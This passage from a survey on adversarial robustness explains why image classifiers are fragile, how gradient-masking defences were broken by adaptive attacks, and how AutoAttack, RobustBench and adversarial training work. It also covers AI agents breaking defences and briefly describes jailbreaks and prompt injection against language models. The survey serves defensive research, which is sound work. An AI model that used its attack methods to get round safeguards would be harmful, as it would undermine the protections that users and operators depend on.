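where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube have an expected squared difference of 1/6 along each axis. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the point must cross the full gap in each of them, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own d directions if the point lies beyond its edge.

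With radii chosen to match the estimated volume of the standard network's region, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the largest L2 distance possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The model therefore explains why the distance shrinks as the dimension grows, but not why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

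If this account is right, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and again on ImageNet. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the ratio of 10 for natural images. Samples looked like noise except in a few low-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, and their regions had ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

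### Does high dimension cause fragility?

This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its regions, and the methods that made some of them robust also changed much else about them. Robustness could lower the dimension, or a change in what the network learns could cause both.

The sampling method also links the two quantities. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to a noise image is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples remain almost identical to the noise they started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, because an estimate from N samples of D-dimensional noise is about D/(1 + D/N). The standard network's figure is therefore almost the same as that of the starting noise. It shows that confident regions lie close to noise images everywhere,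 but it gives little separate evidence about why they do. In a robust network, the search has to move further from the noise and adds structure on the way, which lowers the ratio.

Salvatore and colleagues found that distances measured from natural images closely followed those measured from noise, so the pattern is not confined to noise. A more decisive experiment would reduce the dimension of the regions directly, without adversarial training, and test whether robust accuracy rises.

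### Gradient descent's preference for fragile solutions

Adversarial examples might also persist because training passes over robust networks that would fit the same data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their result depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, meaning its tendency to favour certain solutions among the many that fit the training data. Once such a network classifies all its training inputs correctly, further training with very small steps moves its weights towards a stationary point of this problem:

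minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

Here θ contains all the weights and thresholds, and N is the network's output. Keeping the weights small in this way also maximises the distance from the inputs to the boundary in a linear classifier without a threshold, but it can reduce that distance in a network with a hidden layer.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, each of which has the value √d in one position and zero everywhere else. Half of the inputs belong to each class. Two networks with d hidden units both fit these data perfectly:

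- **Robust network.** Each unit responds to one input and has a threshold that keeps it silent for all the others. Changing the sign of the output takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2.
- **Fragile network.** Each unit has half the weight and no threshold. Every unit but one is then exactly at the point of switching on, and a perturbation can activate all the units of the opposite class at once. A length of 2√2, or about 2.8, changes the sign.

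In 3,072 dimensions, the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to 27.7, about ten times the length that fools the fragile network. But the fragile network has smaller weights and thresholds, so it does better on the problem above.

The general theorem applies when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. In that case, a single perturbation, proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training inputs, flips the sign of the output on every training input when it is added to inputs from one class and subtracted from inputs from the other. Its direction depends only on the data, so it works on every network of this kind that training might produce. The theorem therefore gives a mathematical model of both universal perturbations and transfer.

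The theorem holds only for a limited number of training inputs. For random inputs of dimension d, the limit is roughly √d, or about 55 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. In experiments with d up to 1,000, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation still worked with as many as d^1.5 random inputs. It fooled the network on every input on or near the margin, and these made up at least 92% of the total.

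Real classes contain groups of similar images, and Frei and colleagues extended the result to clustered data. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then worked out what a network learns from such data. Their model has k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and the cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d. They proved that gradient descent makes the weights of every hidden unit approximate an average of all the cluster centres in one class, whereas a robust network would detect each cluster separately. The proof confirmed a conjecture by Min and Vidal in this setting.

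The averaged network is accurate but easy to fool. An image from one cluster matches only one of the averaged centres, but an attacker can move it slightly away from every centre in its own class and towards every centre in the other. These small movements add up, so a perturbation of length about √(d/k) is enough to change the classification. The robust network withstands perturbations of a length proportional to √d, so with ten clusters, averaging reduces robustness by a factor of about three.

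Li and colleagues also proved that training on cluster labels, instead of the two class labels, leads gradient descent to the robust solution. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five, and a ResNet18 trained on the original ten labels distinguished the groups more robustly than one trained on only two labels. The same was true on MNIST for odd and even digits. Finer labels are at best a partial remedy, since ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes still have no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. The proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, a condition that no image dataset comes close to meeting.

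### Where the accounts conflict

The explanations differ most clearly on whether adversarial examples should transfer between networks. If the examples exploit useful non-robust features, they should transfer because separately trained networks learn from similar data. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues also predicts transfer, because the perturbation depends only on the training set. Under superposition, transfer is expected only if different networks arrange their overlapping features in similar ways. High-dimensional class regions explain why every network has errors close to each image, but not why two networks should share them. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network and almost no other, fit this last explanation better than the first two.

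They also differ on how a network's width affects its robustness. If superposition is the main cause, more units for the same number of features should reduce the overlaps and make the network more robust. Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units and found almost no change in the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's output. But their inputs were random points with random labels, so there were no recurring features to store. The experiment therefore does not settle the question for photographs.

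Salvatore and colleagues object that reliance on particular non-robust features cannot explain why the whole region of a class shrinks in dimension as networks become more robust. Li and colleagues see less conflict between the accounts and suggest that a network may combine several robust features into one non-robust feature. Some of the fragility that Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data would then come from training.

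Whether a defence must reduce accuracy depends on why networks are fragile. If they are fragile because they use real but faint patterns, a robust network has to give up information that helps it classify ordinary images. If they are fragile because gradient descent tends towards small weights or averaged features, a better training method could produce a robust network that is just as accurate on the same data. Nakkiran's black and white squares are a clear example of the second case, since stopping training early was enough to keep the network robust.

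## Why most proposed defences failed and how defences are tested now

Researchers began proposing defences long before anyone could explain why networks are fragile. Many of these defences stopped the standard attacks, usually by hiding the gradient that the attacks follow, but the adversarial examples still existed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

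### Four kinds of early defence

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a first network with its scores divided by a large constant, such as 100, before the softmax function, which makes the probabilities less extreme. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities, using the same division. At test time the defender removes the division, so the second network's scores become about 100 times larger and its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. Early tests suggested that distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

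Input transformation defences alter the image before classification to try to destroy the perturbation, and leave the classifier unchanged. Some defenders compressed images as JPEGs or rounded pixel values to fewer levels. Others rebuilt the image from small patches of clean photographs, or used a generative model to replace it with a similar but more typical image.

Detection defences are meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples. They usually rely on some peculiarity of the examples that existing attacks produce, such as unusual sensitivity to noise. Randomisation defences resize the image by a random amount or switch off random units in the network, so that the attacker cannot know exactly what the network will compute.

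### A zero gradient beside a decision boundary

Gradient masking is easiest to see with a single pixel. Suppose a classifier computes the score g(x) = 10(0.50 − x) and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image is x = 0.47, correctly labelled "cat", and the attacker can change x by at most 0.05. The score is 0.3, the probability of "cat" is p = 0.57, and the gradient of the loss is 10(1 − p), or about 4.3. Because the gradient is positive, the attacker raises x to 0.52, which changes the output to "dog".

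Multiplying the score by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged and the boundary still only 0.03 away. But the score at 0.47 becomes 300, so p rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then 10,000 × (1 − 1) = 0, so PGD stays where it started, however many steps it takes. A random starting point would land beyond the boundary one time in five here, but random starts rarely help with thousands of pixels.

An attacker who follows the score instead of the loss avoids this problem, because the score's slope is −10,000 everywhere. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner's score-based attack fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a later CIFAR-10 defence with the same problem. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, which made 100 steps of PGD ineffective. Dividing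 the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a single paper. Combining defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that attacks designed against several combinations defeated all of them with small perturbations.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model specified in each defence's original paper.

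Some of the seven included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose the single-pixel defence rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.04 before computing the original score. The image 0.47 becomes 0.48, and a slightly larger or smaller x gives the same result, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. At 0.48 the gradient of the original score is positive, so the attacker raises x to 0.52. Rounding doesn't change this value, and the label is "dog".

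This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation. The substitute can be any smooth function close to the real step, not just the identity function. The attacker should use it only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward computation, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Attackers used expectation over transformation against random defences, here averaging the gradient over several runs of the defence on the same image. Ten runs per step were enough to reduce a network that switched off random units to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging also broke that defence. It forced a chosen wrong label on every image, even when the attack had to work in ten runs out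 of ten to count as a success.

The table compares accuracy under the strongest attack in the original work with accuracy after re-evaluation.

| Defence | Dataset | First reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
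| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and their reported robustness held up. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced robustness. The new attack lowered the combination's robust accuracy from a reported 80% to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had learned to resist a weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

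Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients:

- A single step fools the model more often than many steps do.
- Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

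These are all signs that an attack is working badly. With no limit on the size of the change, for example, an attacker can replace the picture entirely, so anything below 100% success means the search has failed. Researchers later began to assume that a defence without these signs was free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because the list does not cover every case, a possibility already acknowledged in the 2018 paper.

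### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the finished defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), hardly any defence papers used such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

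One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss stays flat over a very short distance and then jumps. The gradient at any point describes only the flat stretch around it. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step of their attack. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the plain network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

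Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", detected adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how the scores changed. This method easily detects standard attacks. PGD pushes the image deep into the wrong class, where the network is unusually confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just over the boundary, where a little noise changes the label back. Tramèr and his co-authors made examples that fell between these extremes. They took an ordinary image of another class and perturbed the input until its scores matched those of that image. The detector had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught only 17% of these examples, and 10% with a more elaborate version of the attack. It caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

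Some defences failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. One took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm of the result. This leaves the scores mathematically unchanged but makes the computed gradients unstable, and removing the operation broke the defence. Another defence gave random outputs and mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model mislabelled it.

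Every successful attack used known techniques and was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the paper that proposed the defence. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein accepted that no automatic attack could be the last word, but wanted a minimum test that every new defence should face. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can weaken the test by choosing a poor step size:

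1. **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
2. **APGD with a loss based on score ratios.** This version aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
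3. **FAB.** This minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest boundary, again for nine wrong labels.
4. **Square Attack.** This random search makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The ratio in the second attack, in its untargeted form, is

−(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct label has a score of 3 and the next two have 1 and −1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so the trick from the single-pixel example no longer works. On 43 models trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. APGD with the same loss left 54.0%, and APGD with the ratio loss left 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than changing the step size.

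Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models.

RobustBench, the public ranking of defences, uses AutoAttack with fixed datasets, norms and budgets so that its figures are comparable. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. To enter the ranking, a model must give the same output every time it sees the same image, have nonzero gradients, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) adopts the same three rules for a ranking that also covers colour shifts and small displacements of pixels.

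Croce and colleagues explain that no standard test works reliably on the kinds of defence they exclude, and that each such defence needs its own adaptive attack. They acknowledge that their rules may bias the ranking, but they prefer this to listing defences with greatly exaggerated robustness.

### A defence that did well against AutoAttack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise in each, and several of its layers make their own predictions. A rule called CrossMax rescales these so that no single layer or label dominates, then takes the third-highest value for each label. Attacks on the network changed images in ways that people could interpret, such as by adding features of the target class, which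 seemed to show that the network's gradients were meaningful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack worked. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find one, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack step by step. The table gives the defence's accuracy at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

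| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation. The perturbation still fooled the complete defence, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient. A difference of 50 percentage points is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 test images.

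In the first version of the re-evaluation, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage mistakenly measured its perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that the defence keeps some robustness under a correct attack. The corrected results in the table are consistent with that claim, since the robust accuracy of 11% is higher than an undefended network's. It is still far below the 62% measured with AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

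### AI agents that attack defences

AI agents might be able to write adaptive attacks if fixed tests are not enough and few experts have time to write them. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents can do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to below half its clean accuracy. The benchmark contains 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and 51 implementations from real research projects.

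In the first results, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises and either 6 or 9 of the 51 real defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (11) but fewer of the exercises (13). By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Their best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%.

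Most of the difficulty came from the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain.

Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) also had a coding agent develop new attack algorithms for language models, and these outperformed more than thirty existing methods. Tramèr and his co-authors concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but this result makes that less certain.

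### Why language models are harder to test

Research on attacks has largely moved from image classifiers to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that progress is now even harder to achieve and measure. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, which is to cause a wrong label, and a clear budget for how much it may change the image. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a language model to produce forbidden content, has no such clear goal or limit, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the attacker may write anything.

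Strong attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, and gradients are a poor guide to which ones to change. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better jailbreaks by hand than automatic methods do, whereas automatic attacks outperform people on images. A defender therefore cannot easily generate strong attacks for training or testing.

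Results are also hard to judge and reproduce. Researchers often use another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be open to attack itself. A defence can also look safe only because it refuses every request. Companies change their models without announcing it, so later researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

These difficulties vary by attack. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and success is often easy to check, for example by whether the agent sent an email it should not have. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with an attacker that adapts to each one, and found that fixed benchmarks often overestimate how well defences work, as happened with the early image defences.

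Rando and his co-authors consider several objections to their argument. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from a simplified problem to real security. Another is that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, because some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input. They answer that a harmful request can be split into innocent-looking questions, so it is still difficult to define what the model must never say. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but see little progress against worst-case attacks. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems, such as robustness to image changes within a fixed perturbation budget, although even that problem remains unsolved.

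## Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training with single-step perturbations in 2014. Most later work builds on the version by Mądry and colleagues, who used PGD. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences in 2018, the two that held up were both based on adversarial training.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

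minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender trains the network to minimise the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. If this worst-case loss were close to zero on an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. However, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training with it does not prove that the network is robust.

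The training loop alternates between the two problems:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← a random point within the budget
    repeat K times:
        δ ← project(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ))
    loss ← average of L(θ, x + δ, y)
    θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to θ)
```

Lines two to four run a PGD attack on the current network with its weights fixed. The fifth line compares the network's output on the attacked images with the original labels. The last line keeps the attacked images fixed and updates the weights with learning rate η. The loop then discards the perturbations because they were made for the old weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set K to seven and used the same budget and step size as in their tests. They saw no need for restarts, since each image gets a new random start each time it is used.

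"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised accuracy under the attack to 45.8%.

Adversarial training needs large networks, because the decision boundary has to pass around a box of perturbed images for each training image instead of a single point. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

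The robust MNIST network was small enough to inspect, and its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter acts as a brightness threshold, so slightly darkening or lightening a pixel well below the threshold has no effect. Mądry and colleagues tried to build this and similar tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

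The inner loop greatly increases the compute needed for training. Roughly, a forward pass takes one unit of compute, the gradient for the pixels or intermediate layers takes another, and the gradient for the weights takes a third. An ordinary update therefore takes 3 units, and ten attack steps add 20. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose method also processes the clean images, estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary one.

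### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation works

The weight update treats δ as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. A theorem by Danskin justifies this when a single perturbation δ* is the worst. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A small change to the weights may slightly move the worst perturbation, δ*, but near a maximum such a move hardly affects the loss. If δ* is at a corner of an L-infinity ball, it usually does not move at all.

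The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because it requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks lack, and because PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that the update still lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, and they observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading if the attack stops far from the maximum.

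A different problem arises when two perturbations tie for the highest loss, because training on one can raise the loss at the other. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is (1, 2) at perturbation A and (1, −2) at perturbation B. If PGD finds A, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.01, −0.02). The loss falls by 0.05 at A but rises by 0.03 at B, so the worst-case loss goes up. A smaller learning rate reduces this rise but doesn't eliminate it.

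Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes their remedy as combining the gradients at several perturbations. In the counterexample, the gradients at the two perturbations, A and B, average to (1, 0), and a step against this average lowers the loss at both. On CIFAR-10, the remedy made robustness rise faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

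Adversarial training, which alternates between attacker and defender, can also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen even with a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. In their model each side moves all the way to its best response, whereas real training changes the weights a little at a time, so the result shows a possible failure rather than how training behaves in practice.

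### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the clean image wrong, or it may get it right but have a boundary within ε of it. Robust error is the sum of these two shares. Their method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

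Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities, and D measures how much two such lists differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the output was right, and β sets its weight. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.)

The training loop changes in two places. The attack now maximises D instead of the loss for the correct label. It starts from the image plus a little noise, because D is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero. The update then uses both terms. Since the second term does not involve y, training can also use unlabelled images.

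With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under the same attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A version of TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Much of the advantage of TRADES on CIFAR-10 had another cause, explained in the section on robust overfitting.

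### Catastrophic overfitting

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to replace PGD with one sign step. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way, it correctly classified 95.1% of images attacked with a single step, more than the 90.3% it achieved on clean images. Its accuracy against seven steps of PGD was 0.0%.

Training can lower the loss on adversarial images made with a single gradient step in two ways. It can make the network robust, or it can change the loss surface so that a single step no longer finds a perturbation that fools the network. The second amounts to unintentional gradient masking.

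*Fast is better than free* (2020) made single-step adversarial training viable again by starting each attack from a random point within the perturbation budget. It gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the failure in which accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. Its safeguard was to test the network with PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy collapsed.

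Random starts mostly postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), random starts help by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps it where the loss is nearly linear. They no longer prevent the collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

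*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that success depended on the ability to recover from collapse, and that random starts were not essential. Training without them remained robust if a few batches of PGD followed each collapse.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that after a network collapsed during training at a fixed budget such as 8/255, its accuracy dropped sharply for single steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to handle perturbations close to the size it saw in training, but it still made errors on some smaller ones, which PGD could find.

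Their remedy has two parts. The first is a warning signal, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the start and end of the step. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point the same way. In one run, this similarity began to fall around batch 3,775, while the accuracies against single-step and PGD attacks did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. The signal adds almost no computation because training computes nearly all of both gradients anyway. The second part draws a random step size for each pixel value, up to a limit that shrinks as the loss becomes less linear. With one set of hyperparameters, this prevented the collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried.

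### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong attack avoids that collapse, but accuracy on attacked test images still declines gradually late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked test accuracy under ten-step PGD. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps rising.

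The table lists the best robust accuracy reached during training and the robust accuracy at the end. The L-infinity budgets are the usual ones, and the L2 budget is 128/255 except on ImageNet, where it is 76/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | L-infinity, best | L-infinity, final | L2, best | L2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
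| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the best point. Doing so gave plain PGD training 56.8% on CIFAR-10, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had also stopped early. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over PGD training. (They picked the best point by its test accuracy, which flatters the result a little.)

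Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights, smoother learning-rate schedules, larger and smaller networks, masking out patches of the training images, and blending pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but accuracy then varied widely from one epoch to the next.

### Flat minima and hard examples

One explanation is based on the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. This surface differs slightly between the training and test images. If the loss rises steeply around the weights that training found, this small difference can make the test loss high. The difference has less effect on the test loss when the minimum is flat.

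Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, added random noise to each layer's weights, in proportion to the overall magnitude of those weights, and measured how much the loss on freshly attacked images rose. Making the noise proportional matters because rescaling a network's weights can change its apparent curvature without changing its predictions. In one case, rescaling alone changed a standard curvature measure from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936.

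Flatness fell as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping gives a flatter minimum. Across many training methods on CIFAR-10, the flatter networks were also more robust. Some of those methods are designed to find flatter minima, such as adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. These methods improve robustness, which suggests that flatness is more than a by-product, though Stutz and colleagues note that adversarial weight perturbation still needs early stopping.

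A second explanation is that the network overfits the hardest training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest did not change.

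Attacks make hard images especially influential in training, as a linear classifier illustrates. With the logistic loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose a hard image has a score of 1 and an easy one a score of 5, and the attack lowers both scores by 1. The value of 1 − p rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard image, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for the easy one. Training therefore concentrates on the images least typical of their class, and the network eventually memorises them.

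Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the hardest training images raised robust accuracy, and that this helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. It is hard to determine how many images to leave out, so they propose keeping them all and softening each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, so that a very hard image of a cat is labelled as mostly cat instead of entirely cat.

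Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute the fault to the training objective. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, they argue that the attacker and defender should not optimise the same quantity in opposite directions.

### Theory of robust generalisation

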